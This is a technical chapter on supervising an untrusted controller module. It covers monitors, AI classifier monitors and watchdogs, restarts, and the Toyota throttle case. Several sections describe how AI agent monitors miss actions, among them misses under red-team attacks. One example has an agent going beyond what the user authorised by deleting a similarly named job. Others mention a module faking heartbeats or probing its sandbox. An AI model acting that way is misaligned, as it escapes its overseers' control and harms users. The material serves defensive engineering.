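Observation inside the module gives the most detail but is the easiest to falsify. A module writes its own log, and an AI agent writes its own explanation of its plan, so either may be inaccurate. Checks inserted into the module's code can be trustworthy if the module can't bypass them. Schneider describes prototypes that insert a whole security automaton into a program's code, much as software fault isolation inserts masks.

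The kernel records a module's system calls, so the module can't falsify the record without first taking over the kernel. Recording also adds little overhead, because the program has to enter the kernel anyway to make each call. But if the monitor records only the type of each call, it can't distinguish a module that returns 100 from one that makes the same calls and returns 40.

A network monitor that checks only destinations has the same difficulty, as in the Claude Cowork leak.

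The physical result is the hardest for the module to falsify, but it arrives late. Suppose a fully open valve raises the water by 1 millimetre a second and the level sensor is accurate to 5 millimetres. A wrong setting then takes about five seconds to show, by which time the module has made 50 proposals. Household water use makes the level even harder to interpret. The monitor should therefore check each proposed setting before the valve moves and use the sensor to test its own model of the tank. Neither the sensor nor the valve shows whether the module has leaked the record.

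The monitor must check the same data that the host later uses, wherever it runs the check. Anthropic gives the example of file paths, where the monitor should follow any links in a path before approving it, because a link in a permitted folder can lead outside that folder. Similarly, if the module returns its setting as text, the monitor and the valve's driver might interpret the text differently, so the monitor should pass on the number it checked instead of the text.

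### Monitors that learn what is normal

The monitors described so far need someone to write the rules in advance. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) instead used anomaly detection, which learns a program's normal behaviour from examples and treats departures from it as signs of trouble. They recorded the order of a program's system calls and noted which calls followed which others within a short window.

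Their worked example uses a distance of up to three places. The first line is the normal run and the second is a new one:

```
normal   open  read  mmap  mmap  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
new      open  read  mmap  open  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
```

Only the fourth call differs, but it produces four pairs that never occurred in the normal run. For example, one "open" comes directly after another. A run of eight calls has 18 pairs of calls that are at most three places apart, so the mismatch is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

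Forrest and colleagues then built a record for sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the record. With sequences of six calls, other common programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against this record, while successful attacks on sendmail had rates of 0.3% to 4.2%.

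That range makes it hard to choose a threshold. A harmless mistake that left two mail accounts forwarding messages to each other in a loop had a mismatch of 1.8%. A threshold high enough to ignore the loop would have missed the weakest attack and one run of another. Forrest and colleagues called their results preliminary and hadn't measured false alarms on a mail server in regular use.

They also ignored the contents and timing of system calls, and expected to miss attacks that use only normal sequences. For the tank, the method might therefore detect an attacker who took over the module and started a new program, but it wouldn't detect a harmful valve setting. Each record also applies to only one version of a program. If an AI agent rewrites the module every day, the operator has to build a new record every day, or the monitor will report ordinary changes as anomalies.

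### AI classifiers as monitors

Newer monitors use an AI model to judge whether an action is acceptable. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks many of the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one such case, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

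The 83% comes from a test of only 52 real actions, of which the classifier missed 17%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The test also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case before deciding. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through:

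| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Missed, 52 overeager actions | Missed, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it should block. Anthropic found that including the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

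People did much worse in a later experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. Still, the gap is large enough to be evidence against relying on people to approve every action.

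The classifier's miss rate varies greatly with the test. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial cases, and after improvements it missed 7% of them. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. An operator can't assume that any of these percentages applies to the tank's agent. A test on the kinds of action that agent takes would give the best estimate. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

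### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with excellent test results can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a group of modules takes a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones:

```
real alarms      10 × 0.99         =     9.9
false alarms     999,990 × 0.001   ≈ 1,000
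share real       9.9 / 1,010       ≈ 0.98%
```

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. An engineer who spends five minutes on each alarm would need 84 hours to review one day's 1,010 alarms.

Detecting more of the harmful actions hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all 10 would still produce about 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001% would leave only 10 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would then be real. Axelsson reached the same conclusion in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. He estimated that even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Citing research on factories and power stations, he argued that operators stop trusting an alarm well before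 most of its warnings are false.

Counting alarms by session can help. Suppose the million actions come from 1,000 sessions of equal length, and all 10 harmful actions occur in one of them. An average session then has one false alarm, while the harmful session has about 11 alarms and stands out. This works only if false alarms are spread fairly evenly, but a harmless, unusual task may set off many at once.

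The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. At auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4%, a million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms, far too many for people to examine. When Claude Code blocks an action, it therefore gives the agent the reason and lets the agent try another approach. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The tank module makes 864,000 proposals a day, so a 0.1% false alarm rate means 864 false alarms. If the supervisor responds by replacing one setting for 100 milliseconds, the households won't notice. If it calls an engineer each time, somebody will soon switch the monitor off. A fixed rule, such as a limit on how far the valve may move, avoids statistical error, but it still blocks harmless actions if the operator sets it too strictly. It makes sense to use fixed rules wherever the operator can state what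 is forbidden, and to reserve statistical monitors for behaviour that is hard to define.

### Isolation and visibility

A stronger boundary around a module often makes the module harder to monitor. Anthropic encountered this with Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Companies testing Cowork asked why their security software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers, couldn't monitor the agent's activity. The whole virtual machine appeared on the host as a single process, and the software couldn't inspect the programs inside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

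A monitor on the host is out of the module's reach, but with Firecracker it sees mostly numbered disk blocks and network packets, so it is hard to tell which file the module has opened. A monitor inside the virtual machine can see that detail, but a module that takes over the guest kernel could alter or disable the monitor. gVisor is a compromise because its second kernel handles each system call outside the module and could pass a record of it to a monitor.

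The conflict is much less serious if every important action has to pass through the supervisor. The tank module can run in a virtual machine that hides all its calculations, as long as the supervisor fetches the forecast and checks each proposed setting. The monitor can then observe every request the module makes and every number it returns. A general office assistant is harder to supervise this way because it works with many files and services, and a harmful change to a document may look like ordinary editing from outside.

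## Watchdogs and heartbeats

A monitor judges what the module does, so it has nothing to judge when the module hangs. Catching a hang takes a watchdog.

The simplest watchdog is a hardware counter. Odom (2017), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, describes it as a device that forces a reset if it hasn't received a signal in time. It works in four steps:

1. When the controller starts, software sets the counter to a starting value, say 300 milliseconds.
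2. The counter counts down by itself, whatever the processor is doing.
3. Healthy software signals the watchdog before the counter reaches zero, and the countdown starts again from the top.
4. If the counter does reach zero, the watchdog triggers the processor's reset line, and the processor restarts.

A watchdog can restart the system without help from the software, which matters because a hung program can't restart itself. Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* opens with the Clementine spacecraft, which mapped the moon for two months in 1994, then set off for an asteroid. Its computer could fire the thrusters but was meant to do so only in emergencies. After an arithmetic error on 7 May, the thrusters fired until the fuel was gone, and Clementine never reached the asteroid. A forced restart in the first few seconds would probably have saved most of the fuel.

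A hardware watchdog usually restarts the whole machine, while a software watchdog can restart just the part that failed. QNX's *Software watchdog* adds that a software watchdog can also save a copy of the failed program's memory for engineers to study. In the tank controller, the supervisor can act as the module's software watchdog, and a hardware watchdog can restart the controller if the supervisor stops.

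### Stricter watchdogs

A plain watchdog accepts any signal that arrives in time. Suppose a bug traps the module in a short loop that includes the signalling instruction. The signal then arrives every millisecond and the counter never gets near zero, but the valve gets no new settings.

A windowed watchdog also rejects signals that come too early. For the tank, it might accept a signal only if it comes 50 to 300 milliseconds after the previous one. *Windowed Watchdog Increases Fault Coverage in Sensitive Applications* (Corson, 2005) recommends a windowed watchdog outside the processor where people's safety is at stake, as in anti-lock brakes and steering. The method works better over a short wire than over a network. If messages are due every 100 milliseconds, and one is 60 milliseconds late but the next is on time, they arrive 40 milliseconds apart and the watchdog restarts a healthy module.

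A stuck module can also signal at the right rate, for example if a timer inside it keeps running. A question-and-answer watchdog catches this by sending a new number each time and checking the reply the module calculates from it, so a loop that repeats the same signal fails. But if one small routine can produce the reply by itself, it may keep doing so while everything else hangs. Designers can avoid this by having different parts of the program each supply a piece of the reply.

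Program-flow supervision checks the steps between signals. The tank module reports a checkpoint after reading the level, another after calculating a setting and a third after returning it. The supervisor compares their order with a list of permitted sequences, much like one of Schneider's security automata. This catches a module that skips the reading and keeps calculating from an old level. According to its change history, AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), a standard for software in cars, added this check in 2010 under the name "logical supervision", along with windowed watchdogs and a limit on the time between checkpoints.

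The table shows which faults each type would catch in the tank module:

| Fault | Plain | Windowed | Question and answer | Program flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Signals every millisecond in a loop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Signals every 100 milliseconds but does nothing else | no | no | yes | yes |
| Skips the sensor reading | no | no | no | yes |
| Returns 100 for a nearly full tank | no | no | no | no |

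The monitor must catch the last fault, because the module performs every step on time. The module also produces the answers and checkpoints itself, so they are good evidence about bugs but not about malice.

### Choosing a timeout

Between separate processes or computers, the signal is usually a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals. Suppose the tank module runs on its own small computer and sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds. The supervisor restarts it after 300 milliseconds of silence, when the third heartbeat in a row is missed. The supervisor therefore reacts 300 milliseconds after the module fails if it fails just after sending a heartbeat, and about 200 milliseconds after if it fails just before the next one is due.

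Suppose also that the connection loses 1% of heartbeats, each independently of the others:

```
chance of losing three in a row     0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001
heartbeats per day                  864,000
needless restarts per day           864,000 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.86
```

The supervisor would restart a healthy module almost every day. A longer timeout makes this rarer but delays the response to a real failure:

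| Timeout | Needless restarts | Delay after a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 86 a day | 100–200 ms |
| 300 ms | 0.86 a day | 200–300 ms |
| 400 ms | one in about 4 months | 300–400 ms |
| 500 ms | one in about 32 years | 400–500 ms |

Each extra 100 milliseconds of delay makes needless restarts a hundred times rarer. The water in the tank rises by 1 millimetre a second, so each extra 100 milliseconds lets it rise at most a tenth of a millimetre further, and 400 or 500 milliseconds is a better choice than 300. The choice is harder for a car on a motorway, which travels about 3 metres in 100 milliseconds.

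These figures assume that losses are independent, but real losses often come in bursts. Suppose the connection still loses 1% of heartbeats, but half of all losses are followed by another. There are then about 4,320 bursts a day, and a quarter of them last for at least three heartbeats, causing 1,080 needless restarts a day instead of 0.86. Even with a timeout of 500 milliseconds, there would be 270. An operator should therefore measure how long the gaps last on the connection, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to their length.

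Some systems use a far longer timeout. In an example from *Failure Detector Configuration* for Hazelcast, software that spreads data over many computers, each computer sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds and is excluded after 120 seconds of silence, or 24 missed heartbeats. That is reasonable where wrongly excluding a computer means copying its data elsewhere, but the tank could overflow in two minutes.

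### Dead or slow

In an asynchronous system, where there is no upper limit on how long a message or calculation may take, no timeout can reliably distinguish a crashed module from a slow one. Suppose the supervisor declares a module dead after some period of silence, however long. The module may have crashed, or it may still be running and send its next heartbeat one second after the timeout. The supervisor has received the same messages in both cases when the timeout expires, so it must make the same decision, which is wrong if the module is still running. Waiting forever doesn't help either, because the supervisor would then never act on a real crash.

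Silence can prove a failure if delays have a known limit. If the module always finishes within 100 milliseconds and the cable always delivers within 5, a longer silence proves that something has failed, though the fault may be in the cable. Ordinary computers and networks rarely offer such a guarantee. They are nearly always fast but occasionally pause for seconds.

Larrea, in *Efficient Algorithms to Implement Unreliable Failure Detectors*, points out that although reliable detection is impossible in an asynchronous system, most problems don't require it. The basis for this is *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996). A failure detector in their sense is a component that reports which processes it suspects of having crashed, and it may be wrong. They describe detectors by two properties:

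- Completeness concerns missed crashes. In its strong form, every healthy process eventually suspects every crashed process, and never stops suspecting it.
- Accuracy concerns false suspicions. In its strongest form, no process comes under suspicion before it crashes. Weaker forms allow mistakes for a while, or require only that some healthy process escapes suspicion.

It is easy to achieve either property alone, since a detector that always suspects everything is complete and one that never suspects anything is accurate. Chandra and Toueg asked how much of each property a group of computers needs to solve consensus, which means agreeing on one value even though some of them may crash. They proved that a detector can be good enough even if it makes infinitely many mistakes, although some detectors are good enough only if a majority of the computers keep working.

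A false suspicion in such a system only delays agreement, but for the tank it restarts a working module. The supervisor also has to prevent a slow module from returning after its replacement has started, because the host would then receive two proposals. It can do this by killing the suspected module before starting the replacement.

### The phi accrual detector

A fixed timeout gives a yes or no answer and doesn't adapt when the connection gets slower. The phi accrual detector, from a paper by Hayashibara and colleagues, instead gives a level of suspicion that rises with the length of the silence. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, from a toolkit for building distributed programs, calculates it like this:

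```
φ = −log10(1 − F(t))
```

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat, and F is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation the detector estimates from past intervals between heartbeats. F(t) is the estimated share of intervals no longer than t, and 1 − F(t) is the chance that a working module would go longer than t without sending a heartbeat. A φ of 1 corresponds to a chance of 10%, a φ of 2 to 1% and a φ of 3 to 0.1%.

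Suppose the tank's heartbeats arrive every 100 milliseconds on average, over either a steady connection with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds or an erratic one with 60:

| Silence | φ, steady connection | φ, erratic connection |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 200 ms | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 300 ms | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| 400 ms | 50.4 | 6.5 |

With a threshold of 6, the supervisor would act after just under 200 milliseconds on the steady connection and just under 400 on the erratic one. It can also use two thresholds, perhaps preparing a spare module at 3 and killing the old one at 6.

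These probabilities are only as accurate as the assumption that gaps between heartbeats follow a normal distribution. If the steady connection loses 1% of heartbeats, gaps of about 200 milliseconds occur more than 8,000 times a day, but a φ of 6.5 implies a chance of about 3 in 10 million. The formula handles small variations in timing well but handles lost messages badly. An operator can compensate by adding a fixed allowance for one or two missing heartbeats.

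Adaptation can also delay detection. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* explains that a slow or unreliable network raises the mean and variance, so the detector waits longer before it suspects a failure. A module that gradually slows down has the same effect, so the supervisor still needs a fixed upper limit on the wait. Typical settings are also better suited to data centres than to valve control. The University of Illinois lecture slide *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra* gives a detection time of 10 to 15 seconds at a φ of 5 for Cassandra, a distributed database.

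### Toyota's throttle software

All these calculations assume that a heartbeat shows the module is working. That may not have been true for one watchdog, which was part of a dispute over Toyota's cars. In these cars, software and a motor opened the throttle, replacing the mechanical link to the accelerator pedal. Some drivers reported unintended acceleration, and the US road safety agency asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

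NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes several layers of protection in the 2005 Camry. The engine computer had a main processor and a second one that checked it, each with its own hardware watchdog. According to NASA, the lowest-priority task signalled the watchdog. Such a task runs only when nothing more urgent is waiting, so its signal stops if the processor is overloaded.

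NASA examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. It also tested cars and electronics, and did not find the electronics to be a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described. NASA added that not finding proof didn't mean such a fault could not occur.

Michael Barr, a software engineer, reached a different conclusion as an expert for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, which an Oklahoma jury heard in October 2013. The plaintiffs included Jean Bookout and the estate of Barbara Schwarz, who died after a crash in a 2005 Camry (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Barr and three other engineers had examined Toyota's source code for about 18 months.

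According to Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the car's software signalled its watchdog from a timer interrupt. At each tick of a clock, the hardware makes the processor pause its current work and run a short routine. This routine runs even if tasks have died, so it could keep signalling the watchdog.

The software had 24 tasks, and Barr listed what happened when each one died. The watchdog detected one of the deaths. Other protections responded to eight more, mostly by stalling the engine, and in several cases only after the driver moved a pedal. The other 15 deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test. The most dangerous case was Task X, which, according to Barr, calculated the throttle angle and contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described. In one test, Task X died in a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated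 past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

NASA and Barr contradict each other about which code signalled the watchdog. Barr's list of task deaths that the watchdog missed fits his account, since it includes the idle task, normally the lowest-priority task. But the design would have been weak in either case. A signal from the lowest-priority task shows that the processor has time to spare, and the death of another task frees up more time.

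Barr also testified that NASA had worked from wrong information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory corrected flipped bits, but Barr said it didn't. Toyota had told NASA that the stack, the memory for function calls, was at most 41% full, while Barr calculated 94%. If he was right, memory corruption was more likely than NASA thought. He argued that a single flipped bit could kill a task.

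None of this establishes what happened in the crash. Barr said he couldn't name the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence, but he considered the undetected death of Task X more likely than not. He was an expert for one side, and his slides give only his own account of Toyota's reply, which was that the system had several layers of protection. The jury found against Toyota, but a civil jury decides only which explanation is more probable.

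A broader reason for doubt is that reports of unintended acceleration may have spread socially, as Andrew Rae suggested in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (Ladkin, 2013), a discussion among safety researchers. NASA had found that reports increased with publicity. Ladkin replied that this crash happened in 2007, before most of the reports. The evidence that the watchdog could miss dead tasks is much stronger than the evidence that this flaw caused the crash.

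The flaw Barr described has a well-known remedy. Murphy and Barr (2001), in *Watchdog Timers*, had already warned that a group of tasks can hang while they wait for one another. To detect this, each task sets its own flag when it completes a cycle, and one routine checks all the flags before it signals the watchdog:

```
every 100 milliseconds:
    if every task has set its flag:
        clear all flags
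        signal the watchdog
    otherwise:
        send no signal
```

If one task stops running, its flag stays clear and the countdown runs out. Tasks that run less often need their own, longer period.

### Keeping the watchdog independent

A watchdog is useful only if it keeps running when a fault stops the module. Early watchdogs were separate chips beside the processor, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, and many processors now have one built in. A built-in watchdog is cheaper but may depend on the same hardware as the software it supervises.

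The clock is the most obvious dependency that a watchdog can share with the processor it monitors. If they use the same clock and it stops, the countdown stops too. If the clock runs at half speed, a 300-millisecond timeout takes 600 milliseconds. Sharing a power supply causes a similar problem, because a voltage drop can hang the processor and disable the watchdog at the same moment. A watchdog that has to survive such a drop needs its own supply.

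The timeout, the time of the last heartbeat and the watchdog's off switch belong in memory that the module can't write to. Some processors let software lock the watchdog's settings until the next restart, and the supervisor should lock them before it loads the module.

The watchdog must also be able to act without the module's cooperation. A hung module won't respond to a request to exit, so the supervisor has to make the kernel kill the process or, if the module runs on a separate computer, cut that computer's power. NASA reports that in Toyota's design, the throttle motor worked only while both processors enabled it, so either one could switch it off.

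But that processor lacked the information to intervene reliably. Barr testified that its main checks were useless after Task X died, because they had no independent measure of what the driver wanted. He proposed restarting the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle didn't close, and said the necessary inputs were already available. The tank's supervisor should similarly have its own connection to the level sensor, instead of relying on the module for the reading.

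Heartbeats should come from useful work. If a separate timer sends the tank module's heartbeats, they will continue after the calculation has stopped. The supervisor can instead number every level reading and count a proposal as a heartbeat only if it carries the latest number. A proposal with the latest number shows that the module received the new reading and returned a setting, but not that it used the reading. A faulty or malicious module could copy the number and return the same setting every time.

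## Restarting a failed module

When the tank module crashes or hangs, the supervisor can often fix the problem by starting it again. Many failures depend on a rare coincidence of timing, and a fresh copy is unlikely to meet the same coincidence twice. A restart has six steps:

1. Stop the module. The supervisor kills the process and closes the channel that carries its proposals, so that a late one can't reach the host.
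2. Reclaim its resources. The kernel frees a dead process's memory and closes its files, but a lock that the module held in memory it shared with the host may stay locked until the supervisor releases it.
3. Decide which state to keep. The module's configuration is worth keeping, but a half-finished forecast isn't.
4. Start a clean copy of the module.
5. Reconnect its clients. The supervisor opens a new channel to the host and passes the configuration to the new copy.
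6. Replay or reject the requests that were pending. The tank's supervisor should reject them and send a new level reading, because the old one is out of date.

### How much downtime restarts cause

Engineers measure the effect of failures as availability, the share of time for which a component works:

```
availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)
```

MTTF, the mean time to failure, is how long the component runs on average before it fails. MTTR, the mean time to repair, runs from the failure until the component works again, so it includes detection. Suppose the tank module crashes once a day, and the supervisor takes 300 milliseconds to notice and 50 to restart it:

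```
time to failure     86,400 s
time to repair      0.30 s + 0.05 s = 0.35 s
availability        86,400 / 86,400.35 = 0.999996
```

The module is down for about 4 parts per million of the time, or 128 seconds a year. Halving the repair time would improve availability as much as doubling the time between crashes, and is often easier. For the tank, most of the repair time is spent detecting the crash, so a faster start would gain little. But if each restart meant waiting 2.4 seconds for a new microVM, the downtime would rise to 31 parts per million, or about 16 minutes a year.

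The formula doesn't account for how the downtime is distributed. If the valve is stuck fully open, the water rises by about a third of a millimetre during one restart. A single outage of 128 seconds gives the same availability over the year, but the water rises by 13 centimetres. Under the formula, the module also counts as available whenever it returns settings, even harmful ones.

### Restarting Linux drivers

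A module that runs inside the kernel is harder to clean up after than a separate process. Nooks, the 2003 system for isolating Linux drivers, kept a record of every kernel object a driver was using and had a routine for releasing each of 43 object types. The order of release also mattered, because a network card can keep writing packets into memory after its driver fails. Nooks therefore freed that memory only after the new copy of the driver had reset the card.

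To test Nooks, its developers put five random errors at a time into a running driver or other kernel extension, using the same errors with and without isolation. In 2,000 trials on five extensions, Linux crashed 317 times without Nooks and 4 times with it. Nooks reduced milder failures, such as a network card that stopped sending, only from 512 to 212. It didn't start a recovery for most of the remaining failures because it couldn't detect them.

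The kernel survived, but many applications failed because the restarted driver had lost their settings and connections. *Recovering Device Drivers* (Swift, Annamalai and colleagues, 2004) addresses this with a "shadow driver", a small piece of trusted code that receives a copy of every call between the kernel and the driver. While the driver works, the shadow does little more than record the driver's configuration, open connections and unfinished requests.

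When the driver fails, the shadow takes its place. It answers requests from its records where it can, and otherwise drops them, queues them, makes the caller wait or reports that the device is busy. Meanwhile it starts a clean copy of the driver, reopens the connections and repeats the configuration commands. The shadow depends only on the interface shared by all drivers of one kind. The shadow for sound cards had 666 lines of code and could serve 48 Linux drivers with a total of about 119,000 lines.

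Handling pending requests was the hardest part. If a driver crashes after sending a request to its device but before reporting that the request is complete, the shadow can't determine whether the device carried it out. Repeating the request may do the work twice, and cancelling it may lose the work. Disks and networks can handle repeated requests, but a printer would print the page again, so the shadow cancels requests to devices like printers. The tank's interface avoids this problem because setting the valve to 40 twice has the same effect as setting it once. If the module instead returned changes, such as "open by 10 more", a repeat could let in too much water.

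Swift and colleagues ran ten applications, including a music player, a file transfer and a database, and made the driver that each one relied on fail:

| System | Ran normally | Ran with faults | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Nooks | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nooks with shadow drivers | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A restart can depend on the component that failed, as it did in the three crashes under Nooks. Nooks unloaded the disk's driver and then needed to read the driver's file from that disk. The shadow avoids this by keeping in memory what it needs for a clean start. A supervisor that stores its spare copy of the tank module behind the module's own storage connection would have the same problem.

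These ten tests used a bug that Nooks detects easily. Swift and colleagues also ran 2,100 trials with random errors, in which recovery was much more reliable than detection. Nooks detected 65% of the 390 failures, and the shadow recovered from all the detected ones. The researchers started recovery by hand for the other 135, and it worked in 127 cases.

However, the researchers removed the errors during each recovery, so the trials don't measure how well restarts work when the fault remains. Such faults may be common. Swift and colleagues also searched a Linux mailing list for fixes to driver crashes and found 31, only 11 of which they identified as fixing transient bugs. A restart can't cure recurring bugs, though these are probably over-represented among fixes because they are easier to find.

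Recovery also took time, mostly because the driver had to find and set up its hardware again. Sound stopped for a tenth of a second, disk access for about four seconds, and one network card for about five. In five seconds, the tank would miss 50 proposals. Swift and colleagues advise against hiding failures from programs with real-time deadlines, which do better if they are notified and can respond. The tank's host should therefore be notified that the module is down, so that it doesn't wait for a setting.

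### MINIX 3 and microreboots

MINIX 3, an operating system from the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, runs each driver as a separate process. Its "reincarnation server" does much the same job as the tank's supervisor. *Failure Resilience for Device Drivers* (Herder, 2007) lists what can trigger a restart: an exit, a processor exception, a missing heartbeat, a complaint from another component, or a user who kills or updates the driver. A short script then controls the response and may log the error, email an administrator or double the delay before each new attempt.

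Herder tested this by killing a network driver every 1 to 25 seconds. Every restart succeeded. Recovery took 0.36 seconds on average, because TCP, the protocol that resends lost network data, waits for a timeout before resending. Crashes reduced performance by 25% when they happened every second, but by only 1% when they happened every 25 seconds.

The MINIX 3 team then changed instructions in running network drivers at random, to imitate common programming errors:

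| Campaign | Faults | Driver failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 talk | over 12,500 | 347 | all restarts worked in an emulator, 99% on real hardware |
| December 2007 talk | 2,400,000 | 18,038 | all recovered |
| 2009 paper | 3,400,000 | – | no system crash, one hang |

On real hardware, some cards needed a low-level reset that the driver couldn't perform. Herder, Bos and colleagues (2009) also suspect that faulty hardware caused the one hang. Restarting the software can't repair a device that stays in a bad state.

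The campaigns are strong evidence that a failing driver won't bring MINIX 3 down, but the fault counts make them look larger than they were. The 2.4 million faults in *Isolating Untrusted Extensions* (Herder, 2007) came from 24,000 trials with up to 100 faults each. The 18,038 failures include only those the system could detect: 10,019 processor exceptions, 7,431 cases where the driver noticed an internal error and quit, and 588 missing heartbeats. A driver that kept running and returned wrong data wouldn't appear in the count.

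Network drivers are also among the easiest components to restart, because they keep little state and TCP replaces the data they lose. When a sound or printer driver crashes and restarts, the stream is interrupted and the application has to deal with the gap. In *MINIX 3*, Tanenbaum, Appuswamy and colleagues (2010) reported that the operating system still couldn't transparently recover components with a lot of internal state, such as a file system. Saving regular copies of that state wasn't practical, because it changes thousands of times a second. They were experimenting with keeping duplicates and checksums of the data inside each component, so that after a crash another program could work out which data was still valid.

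Another solution is to keep important state outside the component. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) did this in *Microreboot*, using an auction website built from small Java components. Bids and users' sessions were kept in stores outside the components, so restarting a component lost only the work in progress. Restarting one component took roughly half a second, compared with about 19 seconds for the server process. In a test with simulated users and deliberate faults, each process restart caused 3,917 requests to fail on average, compared with 78 for each component restart. If restarting one component didn't help, the recovery software restarted a larger part of the system.

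False alarms also do less harm when a restart is quick and loses nothing. If the tank module can restart this way in 50 milliseconds, the supervisor can use a shorter timeout, even though it will sometimes kill a healthy module.

### When to stop restarting

A restart policy needs a limit, because a module that crashes immediately after every start would otherwise keep the supervisor busy forever. Each restart also gives a module another attempt if it is probing the limits of its sandbox.

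Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, builds such limits into its supervisors. A supervisor in Erlang is a process that does nothing except start, watch and restart other processes, which may be supervisors themselves. Together they form a tree. Suppose the tank module consists of three processes that start in this order: a reader that smooths the level readings, a forecaster that uses the smoothed readings, and a proposer that uses the forecast. If the forecaster fails, the response depends on the supervisor's strategy:

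| Strategy | Processes the supervisor restarts |
|---|---|
| one_for_one | forecaster |
| rest_for_one | forecaster and proposer |
| one_for_all | reader, forecaster and proposer |

A fourth strategy, simple_one_for_one, works like the first, but for many identical processes that start on demand. The second strategy fits the tank best because the proposer may still hold a bad forecast, but the reader doesn't depend on it.

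By default, an Erlang supervisor allows one restart in any five seconds. If a second is needed within that time, the supervisor stops all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above then restarts the whole group or, if it has reached its own limit, stops too. If the top supervisor stops, so does the program. Restarts widen in this way because a fault that returns so quickly probably lies outside the failed process, perhaps in something a wider restart would reset. But the limits multiply across levels. According to Erlang's documentation, if two levels each allow ten restarts, a crashing process may restart 100 times before the failure goes any higher.

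A limit over a short window also misses slower failures. A module that crashes every six seconds never exceeds the default limit, but it crashes 14,400 times a day. With the tank's repair time of 0.35 seconds, it is down almost 6% of the time. The supervisor should therefore have a second limit over a longer period, such as ten restarts a day.

By default, Kubernetes, the usual system for running containers on many machines, keeps restarting a failed container that is meant to run continuously, with no limit on the number of attempts. The first restart is immediate, and the standard delays after that are 10 seconds, 20, 40 and so on up to five minutes. They reset once the container has run for ten minutes without trouble. In 2025 its developers added an experimental option with delays that start at one second and are capped at one minute.

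Growing delays protect the rest of the system from constant restarts and suit a failure that ends by itself, such as a database going offline for a while. But the tank would miss 100 proposals during the first 10-second delay alone. The tank's supervisor could combine the two methods by handing the valve to the fallback controller after three failures in 10 seconds, then retrying the module at growing intervals without using its output.

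### Faults that survive a restart

The simplest case is a fault that recurs on the same input. Suppose the level sensor breaks and reports 0, and the module crashes because it divides by the reading. The new copy gets the same reading and crashes too. If each copy runs for 100 milliseconds and takes 350 to replace, the formula gives an availability of 22%, but the module never returns a useful setting. Replaying pending requests makes this worse, because one of them may have caused the crash. A supervisor can discard a request after it has coincided with two crashes, but the broken sensor will keep reporting 0, so someone has to repair the sensor or the module.

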